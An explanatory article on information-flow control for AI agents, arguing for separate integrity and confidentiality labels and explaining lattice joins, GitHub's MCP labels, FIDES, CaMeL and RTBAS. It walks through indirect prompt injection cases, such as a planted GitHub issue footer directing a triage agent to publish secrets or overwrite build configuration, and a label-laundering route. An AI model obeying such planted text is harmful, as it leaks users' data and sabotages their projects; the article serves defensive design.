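# Separate integrity and confidentiality labels in permission policies for AI agents

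## How an agent can be hijacked and how it can leak data

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by using other software, for example to search a mailbox or edit a file. An agent often reads text that strangers wrote while it holds data that strangers should not see. The outside text can steer the agent's actions, or the private data can leak. Some permission systems therefore attach two labels to everything the agent reads. An integrity label records whether someone untrusted may have written or influenced the data, and a confidentiality label records who may receive it. The software around the model checks both labels before it carries out an action the model requests.

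### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it tools, which are functions in ordinary software. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, called the agent loop. An application sends the model a prompt that contains the task and a description of each tool with its parameters. The model returns either an answer in plain language or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run one of the functions with arguments the model chooses. The tool call is only text, so the application has to parse it and then run the function or decline to. The application adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer.

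Costa and colleagues put the loop into a small formal model. The planner is the part of the agent that picks the next step, and it has three to choose from: query the model with a certain history and set of tools, call a tool, or finish. The simplest planner passes the whole history to the model every time and makes every call that the model requests. A tool *f* is a function

*f* : D × str\* → D × str

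where D is the set of possible states of the data that the tools work on (files, mailboxes and the like) and str is a string of text. The tool takes the current state and some arguments, and gives back a new state and a text result. One call can therefore cause trouble at several points. Its arguments may carry data to an outsider, and its change to the state may do damage. Its result also goes back into the conversation, where it can influence every later step.

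That last route exists because of how the model receives the conversation. The software keeps it as a list of messages, each with a role: *system* for the developer's standing instructions, *user* for the task, *assistant* for the model's output and *tool* for results. Before each query, it joins the list into a single prompt string. The roles can mark where a tool result begins and ends, but nothing inside the result separates information from instructions. If a web page contains a product description in one paragraph and an instruction to send an email in the next, both arrive in the same message and the same form. A well-trained model will usually treat the second paragraph as material to report on, but this is a learned tendency that no rule in the software enforces.

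### The triage agent and the planted issue

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) uses the example of an agent for GitHub, the site where programmers keep code in repositories and users report problems as "issues". The agent triages new issues by reading and classifying them, and it sometimes replies. It has four tools: `read_issue` fetches an issue, `read_file` reads a file from the repository so the agent can quote the relevant code, `write_file` lets it correct obvious typos, and `post_comment` publishes a reply under the issue.

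Strangers can open issues in a public repository. In Microsoft's scenario, an attacker opens one that looks like an ordinary bug report, with a build error and a request for help, and ends it with a paragraph styled as an official notice. The paragraph claims a permission that nobody gave and tells the agent to publish a file of secrets in its reply. A person would see a bug report with a strange footer, but the model receives "one continuous string of text". If the model follows the footer, the agent needs only two tool calls to read the private file and post it as a public comment. The footer could instead tell the agent to call `write_file`, for instance to overwrite the configuration of the project's automated builds.

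This is indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, to make it act for the attacker. The attacker never addresses the agent, which reads the planted text while carrying out the user's own innocent request ("deal with the new issues"). Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a real demonstration of the GitHub case from about a year earlier, against coding assistants that reach GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A stranger posted an issue in a public repository asking for material from a private one, and an assistant working for someone with access to both could copy the private material into a public comment.

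### Hijacking without a leak, and a leak without hijacking

Hijacking and data leaks can each occur without the other, although in both GitHub attacks the attacker hijacks the agent to make it leak data.

A rule about who may see what would not catch attacks that do harm without leaking data. The overwritten build configuration exposes no secret, because the repository and the file are both public, but the project is still broken or worse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes similar test scenarios. In one, a fake marketing email induces an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline. In another, a coding agent asked to fix a bug puts a backdoor into the program instead. Costa and colleagues also mention attackers who only want to run up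 the victim's bill by making the agent take extra turns or use expensive tools.

Exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone not authorised to have it, can also happen without an attacker. In Microsoft's example, an office worker named Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in his inbox. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but is not yet allowed to see them. If the agent uses everything it has read to answer Marco, it may send him the figures. The emails contain no malicious instructions, so even a detector that catches all such instructions would miss the leak.

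### Who is trusted

Costa and colleagues assume that the user and the agent's configuration (the language model, system message and tool descriptions) are trustworthy. Their scheme also relies on the tools' code, because the tools pass on the labels of the data they read. The adversary can tamper with data that the tools fetch from untrusted sources and observe the effects of certain tool calls, but cannot directly see the exchange between the software and the model. On a public GitHub repository, an attacker needs no special access to tamper with data by writing an issue, or to observe the effects by reading any comment that appears under it.

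"Trusting the model" here means assuming only that no adversary has tampered with it. The labels are needed because the model's choices are not always sound. Costa and colleagues add that a model can misread the user's intentions or make needless calls even when all its data is trustworthy, with similar consequences. These assumptions exclude some attackers, such as one who can write a tool's description as well as the data it returns.

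Data sources differ in both confidentiality and trustworthiness. A search of a company database returns confidential, trustworthy data, while a search of the public web returns public, untrustworthy data. The web search may also leave traces that outsiders can see, for example in a website's visitor statistics. The agent's software needs to track both properties for each source, because one does not determine the other.

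### Why train-and-warn defences leave a gap

Developers can make a model better at ignoring planted instructions by training it or by putting a warning in its prompt. Training has helped a great deal, but leading models are still vulnerable. In a public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. All were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The attackers could see the conversation into which their text would go and knew the exact action they had to provoke, so these figures are an upper bound for attacks within a single turn and a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in real use.

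Newer models are harder to hijack. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic reported results on a benchmark that grew out of the same line of competitions. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On a single attempt, the success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2%. In a separate test of 129 browser scenarios, with extra safeguards that screen both incoming text and outgoing tool calls, no attack succeeded. Anthropic was measuring its own model, but the improvement is large enough that a sceptic may fairly ask whether anything further is needed.

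Attackers can try repeatedly. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Only 0.56% of the attempts against Opus 5 in its extended-thinking mode succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A filter on tool results reduced that to 4 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers can seldom practise on their target and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is a fair point about most attackers, but it is less reassuring for a public issue tracker, where a stranger can keep submitting text with almost no effort.

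A defence tested only against known attacks can look stronger than it is. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed injections with ones that an automated procedure revises after observing how the defended agent responds. On a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed injections to 41.8% with revised ones. *MINE* (2026) tests question answering over poisoned documents with an older open model, Llama-3.1-70B. Two defences that put warnings in the prompt let through 61% and 80% of the injections when the attacker matched the planted text to the document's topic. Neither model is close to today's best, so these rates should not be applied to stronger models, but the risk of overrating a defence remains.

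Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) says that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. It offers no proof of the first claim. OpenAI was more cautious in December 2025, when it admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* recalls. On either view, someone deciding today whether an agent may hold both `read_issue` and `write_file` cannot rely on training to stop every injection.

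Another common safeguard is to ask a person to approve each risky action. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of approval requests and that attackers can persuade them to approve. Reviewing the agent's work afterwards is not much better, because a successful injection can also shape the agent's final answer. Most scenarios in the competition required the attacker to hide the harmful action from the user, and thousands of attempts met their scenario's full criteria.

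With a check outside the model, the model still proposes tool calls, but separate code decides which of them run. If that code refuses every `write_file` call that untrusted text may have influenced, the attacker can't get around it by rewording the issue, because the code checks only where the text came from and never interprets it. The same rule also blocks honest requests that arrive in an issue, and much of the work on these systems aims to reduce that problem.

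### Label, propagate, check

The name for this approach is information-flow control. Microsoft describes it in three steps:

1. Label the data. When data enters the agent, the software marks its trustworthiness and its permitted audience. An issue from a public repository counts as untrusted and public, a file from a private repository as trusted and private.
2. Propagate the labels. Whatever the agent derives from the data inherits the restrictions of its sources. A summary of an untrusted issue stays untrusted, and a reply that draws on two emails may go only to people who could read both.
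3. Check before acting. Before each tool call a policy engine compares the labels with the rules for that tool. It then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

The policy engine does not depend on the model's judgement, and it always reaches the same decision given the same labels and rules. Microsoft and Costa and colleagues call the protection deterministic in this sense. The protection still depends on correct labels. If a tool presents a stranger's text as trusted, the engine will apply the wrong rule.

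The ideas are about fifty years old. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) modelled secrecy for military and government computers. They defined a compromise as access to information by someone without the proper clearance or without a need to know. Three years later, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning observed that most access controls governed who could open a file but not where its contents went next. Her model assigns each piece of data to a security class, with an operation that gives the class of anything computed from two pieces and a relation that defines which classes may flow into which. The second and third of Microsoft's steps recognisably follow her model.

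Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) addressed integrity separately, arguing that protection concerns both the proper dissemination of information and its validity, and that security policies had so far dealt only with dissemination. Biba distinguished direct sabotage, such as an improper write to a protected database, from indirect sabotage, in which a program is harmed by using data or procedures that a malicious party prepared. A bug report with a planted footer is an example of the second kind. Biba noted that to stop indirect sabotage, a system must know at each access where the information originally came from and what path it took.

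## What each label records and why one label cannot replace both

The integrity label is a very short summary of the history that Biba wanted systems to keep. In its simplest form, it is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and data gets U if someone untrusted may have written or influenced it. The confidentiality label, which some systems call a secrecy label, is in its simplest form either L (low confidentiality, meaning public) or H (high confidentiality, meaning secret).

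*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) expresses integrity as the question "what sources influenced this data?" and confidentiality as "who may observe this data?" Someone labeling a file has to find out who can change it to set the integrity label, and who is allowed to open it to set the confidentiality label. Confidentiality can also change while integrity stays the same. Once Priya's company publishes its quarterly figures, the preview in her email is no longer secret, but publication does not change who could have written the email.

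Both labels have narrower meanings than the everyday words suggest. A GitHub issue opened by a stranger gets U because the stranger could have written anything in it. Most strangers who open issues report real bugs, so U does not mean that the data is false or malicious. A file that only the maintainers can edit gets T even if it is years out of date and no longer correct. H means only that some people are not allowed to see the data, however dull it is.

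### The order of the labels

Software that combines labelled data needs to know which label is more restrictive. Costa and colleagues write T ⊑ U for trusted and untrusted data, and L ⊑ H for public and secret data, where x ⊑ y means that x is at or below y. A higher label lets software do fewer things with the data. Software may send public data anywhere it may send secret data, and to other places too, so H is more restrictive than L. It may let trusted data influence any action that untrusted data may influence, and other actions too, so U is more restrictive than T.

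The convention can be confusing, because "high" confidentiality sits at the top of its order and "high" integrity at the bottom. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, a design for agents that keep results from one request to the next, turn the integrity order over and put untrusted data at the bottom. Their rule for moving data from a source *s* to a destination *d* then has two halves that face opposite ways:

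C(*s*) ⊑ C(*d*) and I(*d*) ⊑ I(*s*)

C and I stand for the confidentiality and integrity of the source and destination. The destination must be at least as secret as the source, and the source must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. Girrens and Wang trace the confidentiality rule to Bell and LaPadula and the integrity rule to Biba. Both conventions forbid the same flows. Putting T above U is closer to ordinary speech, while keeping T below U lets one operation combine both labels.

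### Joins and the four-point lattice

That operation is the join, written ⊔. The join of two labels is the least label at or above both. With two levels, T ⊔ T = T and L ⊔ L = L, while any join that includes U gives U and any join that includes H gives H. A summary of two documents is therefore trusted only if both documents are trusted, and public only if both are public.

The join is the least restrictive label that keeps every source's restrictions, so it adds only restrictions that at least one source already carried. Software could safely mark everything it derives as untrusted and secret, but the agent would soon be unable to do anything. The definition also implies that the order of combination makes no difference and that joining a label with itself changes nothing. An agent that reads an issue and then a file ends with the same label as one that reads the file first, and reading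 the issue twice adds no further restriction.

Researchers in this field use "lattice" to mean an ordered set of labels in which any two have a join. Mathematicians also require any two to have a meet, the greatest label at or below both. Costa and colleagues point out that they never need the meet, so their labels only have to form a join semi-lattice.

To track both properties, the software gives each piece of data a pair of labels, with integrity written first. It compares and joins the pairs one half at a time:

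- (i₁, c₁) ⊑ (i₂, c₂) exactly when i₁ ⊑ i₂ and c₁ ⊑ c₂
- (i₁, c₁) ⊔ (i₂, c₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, c₁ ⊔ c₂)

This construction is the product of the two lattices. Its four points form a diamond, with (T,L) at the bottom, (U,H) at the top, and (U,L) and (T,H) side by side in between.

| Label | Meaning | Everyday source |
|---|---|---|
| (T,L) | trusted and public | the developer's standing instructions to the agent |
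| (U,L) | untrusted and public | a page on the open web |
| (T,H) | trusted and secret | a company's internal database |
| (U,H) | untrusted and secret | a customer's email to a private mailbox |

Costa and colleagues also label the user's own messages (T,L) by default, but they allow other labels where those fit better. A message containing a password, for example, would need a different label.

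The two middle points, (U,L) and (T,H), are incomparable, meaning neither is at or below the other. The agent may send the contents of a web page, labeled (U,L), anywhere, but may not use them to decide every action. It may use a record from the internal database, labeled (T,H), to decide any action, but may send it only to some destinations. If the agent combines the two, the result is labeled (U ⊔ T, L ⊔ H) = (U,H), and both restrictions apply.

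### Reader sets and writer sets

Two levels of secrecy are enough when data is either open to everyone or closed to all outsiders. They cannot enforce a rule that Zhou and colleagues give as an example, that data from customer A must never go to customer B. Both customers' data would be labeled H, so the label would not stop the agent from copying one customer's records into the other's folder.

Costa and colleagues therefore also describe a confidentiality label that lists the people allowed to read the data. The join of two such labels is their intersection. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then only people on both lists may read a text that draws on both:

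{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A label with fewer readers is higher in the order because it is more restrictive. The set of all users is at the bottom and corresponds to L, and the empty set, which permits no readers, is at the top.

Microsoft uses Alex's inbox as an example. Priya's email with the sales figures has the label {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's email has {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, whatever it writes has the label {Alex}, so it may not send the text to Marco or Priya on its own, because neither received the other's email. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, its label would include all three people, the join would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could answer Marco without asking. A two-level scheme would label all these emails H, so the software could not determine whether Marco already has the figures.

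An integrity label can likewise list everyone who may have written the data. Here the join is a union, because anyone who could have contributed to either source could have contributed to the result:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

Data becomes more restricted when its set of possible writers grows or its set of permitted readers shrinks.

The two-level integrity label is a simplified version of the writer set. If the owner of an agent chooses a group W of people to trust, the software can mark data T when all its possible writers belong to W, and U otherwise. This simplification agrees with the join, because the union of two sets inside W is still inside W, and an outsider in either set remains in the union. But it can't express trust in different people for different purposes. With writer sets, the owner of a repository could let text from any regular contributor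 lead to a corrected typo, but accept only text from the core maintainers as grounds for changing the build configuration. With T and U alone, the owner has to use the same trusted group for every tool.

Writer sets and reader sets use the same list of people, but they vary independently, so neither can be worked out from the other. Every employee can put a note in a company's suggestion box, but only a few people read the notes. A notice board has few writers and many readers. Marco wrote one of the emails in Alex's inbox and is not allowed to read another.

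A system can also make one label more detailed than the other. Costa and colleagues use two integrity levels in their example policies, but express confidentiality as sets of readers. Microsoft's later software similarly labels integrity as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality as public, confidential or a list of readers. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that GitHub's Agentic Workflows use sets of tags for both labels, such as a secrecy tag that names a private repository.

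### The same two labels in other notations

Other researchers have arrived at the same pair of labels under different names. In CaMeL, a well-known system that Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any tool results. The software attaches metadata, called "capabilities", to each value the program handles. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds a way to check such programs before they run, describes two parts of this metadata. *Readers* lists who may access a value, and *Sources* records where the value came from. Values from the user count as trusted, while values from a tool may be trusted, untrusted, or trusted under conditions that the software can check only while the program runs.

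CaMeL thus stores the evidence for trust and leaves the verdict to a later check, whereas a T or U label stores only the verdict. The structure is otherwise familiar. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of programs that call language models, writes CaMeL's label as the product

CamelLabel = Sources × Readers

The integrity half of a label is either a finite set of the sources that have tainted the value or a top element meaning "any source". The confidentiality half is either "unrestricted" or a finite set of permitted readers. Comparison and join work on each half separately, as in the four-point lattice. The lowest label has an empty set of sources and unrestricted readers, which corresponds to (T,L).

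Girrens and Wang distinguish CaMeL more sharply from systems based on lattice labels. CaMeL lets a developer write a separate policy for each tool, and they argue that such policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels cannot. The drawback, in their view, is that security depends on every policy being correct and complete instead of on one uniform rule. The two approaches do differ in the rules that use the metadata, but the metadata itself fits in a lattice, as the formula from *The LLMbda Calculus* shows.

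Zhou and colleagues take their labels from an existing library called LIO, which enforces information-flow rules on programs in the language Haskell. LIO uses disjunction-category labels, a notation that Stefan and colleagues introduced in 2011. Each half of such a label is a logical formula made of names. The confidentiality formula "A or B or C" allows any one of the three to read the data. When a program combines two pieces of data, it links their confidentiality formulas with "and" and their integrity formulas with "or". The example with four people then becomes

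(A or B or C) and (B or C or D)

B and C each satisfy this formula alone, which matches the intersection {B, C}. The formula also admits A and D acting together, which a plain set of readers cannot express. Joining integrity labels with "or" weakens the claim about origin, because the result's content may have come from either source.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a program downloads a page from phony.com and then tries to write its content to a destination that requires the user's own level of integrity. The download changes the program's integrity label to "phony.com", so LIO stops the write with an error, regardless of the page's secrecy.

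### The argument against a single mark

A simpler design would use one mark, "tainted", and raise it whenever data is untrusted or secret. Programmers would have less to maintain, and a single mark is easier to explain. The case against it can be set out in five steps:

1. A tool call can do harm because an outsider influenced it, or because it sends data to someone who should not have it.
2. Some data is secret but trusted, and some is public but untrusted.
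3. Secret, trusted data may drive a change to a file, but the agent must not publish it. Public, untrusted data may appear in a public post, but it must not drive the change to the file.
4. A mark that goes up for either property has the same value for both kinds of data.
5. Code that sees only the mark and the requested call must therefore treat both kinds of data alike, and for each call it will be wrong about one of them.

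A single label would mark an agent as tainted whether it had read a private design document that only the maintainers can edit or a page on the public web. Suppose the document says that a setting in another file of the same private repository is wrong. Refusing `write_file` to a tainted agent would block a correction that the maintainers asked for, but permitting it would let the web page's author rewrite the project's files. Refusing `post_comment` would keep the agent from quoting the public web page in a public reply, but permitting it would let the agent publish the private document.

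Secret data can leak without an attacker, as in Alex's inbox. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the data is also trusted. A calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with the user's treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and its email to coworkers reveals the reason. The sensitive entry came from the user, so an integrity label would not have blocked the email. The paper therefore proposes that each tool declare the confidentiality of its data and the trust level of its output as separate labels, along with what the tool can do.

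If the checking code refuses every call while a single mark is set, it stops every call that two labels would stop, but it also blocks calls that two labels would allow. The argument for two labels is therefore about how much useful work an agent can do at a given level of safety. It also assumes that the agent handles both secrets and data from outsiders. An agent that holds no secrets needs only an integrity label, and one that never reads anything from outsiders needs only a confidentiality label.

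*CaMeLoT* uses a single mark, "tainted", but only for a value's origin, so integrity and confidentiality still have separate records. It marks a value as tainted if the source is untrusted, trusted only under conditions, or impossible to determine before the program runs. It leaves the distinction between public and private values to CaMeL's own checks during the run, because the permitted readers may not be known earlier.

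A single scale with more levels avoids the objection to a single mark because it can distinguish all four kinds of data, but it loses information when the agent combines them. Suppose a developer ranks (T,L) as 1, (U,L) as 2, (T,H) as 3 and (U,H) as 4, and gives any combination the higher of its two ranks. If the agent combines a web page at rank 2 with a private document at rank 3, the result gets rank 3, which means secret and trusted. The label no longer records the stranger's influence. If the two middle ranks are swapped, the result is labeled public and untrusted, so the label no longer records that it contains a secret. The developer could add a special rule that 2 and 3 make 4, but the scale would then be the same as the diamond, with numbers for names.

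### Do the two properties go together in practice?

A practical objection is that most organisations' data may not include all four combinations of the two labels. Outsiders can usually read whatever they can write, and an organisation's own staff usually wrote the data it keeps secret. GitHub looks like a good example. Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on labels for GitHub's MCP server, summarises the scheme as treating files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. On that description, whether a repository is public or private determines both labels for any single item in it, so the second label adds no information.

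An agent combines data from several sources, so its context can have a label that none of those sources had. Suppose the triage agent reads a stranger's issue in a public repository, labeled (U,L), and then a file from a private repository, labeled (T,H). The agent's context label, which is the join of the labels of everything in the model's current context, becomes (U,H). This state matters most for the attack that publishes a private file, because the model's context now contains both the stranger's instruction and the private data. Microsoft's policy for this scenario prevents an agent in this state from posting to a public channel, but lets an agent work without interruption if it stays within public repositories or within private ones. A label that recorded only whether a repository was public or private could not represent the combined context.

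The correlation is also weaker than Microsoft's summary suggests. GitHub defines its labels in a small software package, and pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) documents the version from May 2026. The package's labels for file contents match the summary. Files in a public repository count as untrusted because anyone can propose changes to them, while files in a private one count as trusted because only collaborators can change them. But the package marks issues as untrusted in every repository, including private ones, on the grounds that an attacker can control their contents. The documentation of a later version on pkg.go.dev covers many more kinds of data, which together include all four combinations of integrity and confidentiality.

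| Label | Data from GitHub's MCP server |
|---|---|
| (T,L) | published releases, branches and tags of a public repository |
| (U,L) | files, commits and issues of a public repository; entries in the public database of security advisories |
| (T,H) | files of a private repository; lists of team members; the user's own account profile |
| (U,H) | issues of a private repository; security alerts; notification details |

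GitHub's reasons for these labels show that it judges integrity and confidentiality on different facts. Lists of collaborators are trusted because GitHub maintains them, and private because only people who can change the repository may see them, even when the repository itself is public. A security alert is also private, because GitHub restricts who can open it, but it is untrusted because it may quote the suspicious code that triggered it, which an attacker may have written.

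A list of releases can change confidentiality labels while its integrity label stays the same. Only people with write access to a repository can publish a release, so releases are always trusted. A list of releases from a public repository is normally public, but if it includes an unpublished draft, the whole list becomes private because outsiders cannot see drafts. The list is still trusted, and the repository is still public. A rule that derived one label from the other would get this case wrong.

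GitHub labels private files as trusted based on who can change the repository, so the label can miss where the code originally came from. Developers often copy code from public libraries into private projects. When a collaborator adds this code, the file counts as trusted even though strangers wrote most of it. A more detailed record of sources could reduce this weakness in how GitHub assigns the label.

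GitHub also applies a join within a single result. A search can return issues from several repositories, and if any of them is private, the server labels the whole result private. The documentation explains that the items arrive as one block, and once they are in the agent's context, the agent can copy them anywhere together. Labeling each item separately might lead the software to release a supposedly public item that had arrived alongside private data. An empty result counts as public and untrusted because it contains no repository data. It can still reveal that no private issue matched the search, but this is usually a small amount of information.

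The server marks private data only as "private", without listing its readers. When the agent tries to send something out, the software that enforces the policy looks up the readers through GitHub. This keeps the label short and lets the decision reflect any changes to the list of readers since the agent read the data. The software must also record which repository each private item came from, since two private repositories can have different readers.

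Under these labels, an agent can reach (U,H) without mixing any data. For example, a triage agent that works only on a private repository reaches (U,H) as soon as `read_issue` returns its first result.

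## How both labels follow data through an agent run

An issue or a file has its labels when it enters the agent, but the policy engine has to judge what the agent produces afterwards: tool calls, their arguments and the text they send. The software therefore has to compute new labels during the run. Costa and colleagues show how to do this in FIDES, the labeled planner they built at Microsoft. Their simplest version only adds labels to the ordinary agent loop. It is so cautious that it soon restricts most of what the agent does. Refinements by them and others try to relax these restrictions while still tracking which data a stranger may have influenced and which data is secret.

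### The propagation rules

In the simple version, labels spread in four ways:

1. Each data source has a label, which tools pass on in their results. The developer's instructions and the user's task normally start at (T,L).
2. The context label is the join of the labels of all messages so far.
3. A model response inherits the context label. If the response is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments inherit it too.
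4. A tool result takes the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and all the data the tool read. Anything the tool writes takes the same label.

The software assumes that everything in a model's context contributed to every part of its response, because nobody can say exactly which words of a prompt produced which words of an answer.

The rule for tool results can turn a trusted file into an untrusted result because an outsider can affect what the agent reads without writing any of it. If a planted footer leads the agent to open an old configuration file, the footer's author has chosen what enters the context. Confidentiality also spreads through calls. If an agent that has read a confidential plan searches the web for the project's code name, the search returns only public text, but that text reveals what the agent searched for.

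The triage agent's labels change as follows when it reads a stranger's issue in a public repository and then a file from a private one:

| Step | Call and arguments | Data the tool reads | Result | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | (T,L) |
| `read_issue` | (T,L) | (U,L) | (U,L) | (U,L) |
| `read_file` | (U,L) | (T,H) | (U,H) | (U,H) |

The next model response inherits (U,H). If the response is a call to `post_comment`, the call, the choice of issue and the comment text all have that label. From the label, the policy engine can determine that a stranger may have caused the comment and that the comment may contain a secret.

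If the agent read the file first, the context would still end up as (U,H), but the two results would have different labels. The file would be labeled (T,H), because no stranger had influenced the call. The issue would be labeled (U,H), although anyone can read it on GitHub, because the agent had already seen the private file when it chose which issue to fetch. The order makes no difference while the software checks only one context label, but it matters once the software handles results separately.

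Labeling whatever a tool writes stops a hijacked agent from writing the attacker's text into a trusted file, reading the file back and treating the text as trusted. A tool that labels its output by a fixed rule can still let data lose its original label when it is written and read back. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a messaging tool that accepts private data and a companion tool that returns all sent messages as public. An agent can get private text relabeled as public by sending it to its own user and then listing the sent messages. GitHub's MCP server seems open to a similar problem with integrity, since it labels the files of a private repository as trusted regardless of what an agent may have written into them.

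### What rising labels cost

Joins never lower a label, so the context label can only stay the same or rise. If the triage agent works through twenty issues in one run, its context becomes (U,L) at the first issue. If it needs a private file for the third, it handles the remaining seventeen at (U,H), even if none of them involves the file. Zhong and colleagues use the traditional name for this problem, "label creep".

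The label rises as far for harmless data as for an attack, and one unnecessary call is enough to raise it. In one of the tests by Costa and colleagues, the user named the Slack channel for the task, but the model listed all channels anyway. The list included untrusted data, and the agent could no longer finish the task. A developer could start a new run for each issue, which would return the context to (T,L), but the agent would no longer have the information from earlier issues, so it could not, for example, detect that two people had reported the same bug.

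### Labels for fields and arguments

A tool result often mixes data that need different labels. GitHub sets an issue's number and creation time, but a stranger can write its title and body. A mail server may be able to authenticate the sender's address in an email, but it cannot verify that the text is trustworthy. Costa and colleagues therefore let a tool attach a label to the whole result, to individual fields or to anything in between. A label on one part also covers everything inside it. With confidentiality labels, a list of releases could stay public except for its one unpublished draft.

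Labeling each field separately does not help if the software puts the whole result into the context, because the context label then takes the join of all the fields' labels. FIDES therefore compares each field's label with the context label before adding a result to the conversation. If the field's label is at or below the context label, FIDES adds the field itself. Otherwise, it stores the field and its label in a variable and adds only the variable's name.

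When an agent whose context is still at (T,L) calls `read_issue`, the model sees the issue's number and, in place of the text, a variable name such as `#read_issue_0.body`. The context stays at (T,L). The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES inserts the stored text just before that call runs. If the user has asked for a log of all new issues, the model can call `write_file` with the path `triage-log.md` and the variable as the content. The call and the path are then labeled (T,L), and only the content is (U,L). The simple planner would have labeled all three (U,L), so no policy could have distinguished a stranger supplying text for the log from a stranger choosing which file to overwrite.

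Variables can limit the spread of secrecy in the same way. If the agent keeps a private file in a variable, a comment it writes about something else remains public, and only the calls that use the variable become secret. In Costa and colleagues' experiments, FIDES created variables only for untrusted data and relied on policy checks to protect secrets, so the results provide little evidence of how well an agent works when the software hides secrets from it.

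FIDES compares a tool result's label with the context label before deciding whether to hide the result, whereas Willison's earlier Dual LLM pattern hides tool results regardless. Once a context is untrusted, hiding another stranger's issue from the model would protect nothing, so FIDES shows it. It would still hide the private file, because showing it would raise the context's confidentiality label.

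The drawback is that the model has to plan without seeing the data. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data contained. Copying issues into a log is data independent, but answering only the issues that report a failed build isn't, because the agent has to find out which ones do. FIDES gives the model a tool called `inspect` that reveals a variable's content, but using it raises the context label as if FIDES had never hidden that content.

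Models do not always inspect variables when they should. In a banking test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The subject line of the untrusted transaction was in a variable, which the agent did not inspect. It judged the transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The agent broke no rule, since amounts counted as trusted data, but it based the decision on partial evidence.

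### The quarantined model

Some tasks require a language model to process hidden data, but that model doesn't have to be the planner. FIDES can pass the data to a quarantined model, a separate model call that processes untrusted data without access to tools. For example, to log a summary of an issue, the planner calls `read_issue`, asks the quarantined model to summarise the issue stored in the resulting variable, and passes the summary to `write_file`. The summary is stored in a new variable, so the planner never reads the issue or the summary.

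The new variable's label is the join of the context label and the labels of all the data the quarantined model received, so the summary is as untrusted as the issue. The context stays at (T,L), so the planner can move on to the next issue. Girrens and Wang apply the same rule in SPA, because otherwise an attacker could use the quarantined model to "launder" text into trusted data.

The answer can still be wrong despite the quarantine. Costa and colleagues point out that one email in a batch could instruct the model to return an empty summary, which the planner would then pass on. The attacker can spoil a value this way but cannot choose the next tool. The planner also still can't base a decision on the answer without revealing it. FIDES makes an exception for very short answers, such as a yes or no, by deliberately trusting them a little more than their source.

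### Estimating what influenced a response

Variables reduce what goes into the context but leave the rule for model responses unchanged. Other researchers relax the rule itself, because much of the context may not affect a response. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined prompt templates from 2,103 families of open-source repositories. A program fills the slots in these templates, for example with a user's question or a retrieved document. Depending on the model, 12–14% of the filled slots had no visible effect on the output. The cautious rule is therefore right about most inputs to a single call, but an agent that accumulates material over many steps probably carries more that is irrelevant to its next action.

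Siddiqui and colleagues look for a subset of the messages that is enough to produce a similar response. They then generate the response again from that subset alone and label it with the join of the subset's labels. Zhong and colleagues, who offer a competing method, estimate that this approach needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when the lattice has four to six levels. They also object that it labels a response but does not specify what happens to labels in later tool calls.

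Their own system, RTBAS, makes its estimate before the model responds:

1. The software divides the conversation into regions, each with its own pair of labels.
2. A screener picks the regions that seem relevant to the next step.
3. The software joins the labels of those regions.
4. It removes every region whose label is not at or below that join.
5. The model produces its response from what remains, and the response takes the joined label.

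If the response is a tool call that the policy does not allow at that label, the software asks the user to confirm it. Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One uses a second language model to identify which regions matter. The other uses a neural network to judge each region from a small open model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier word. This network was right about 81% of the time on test data.

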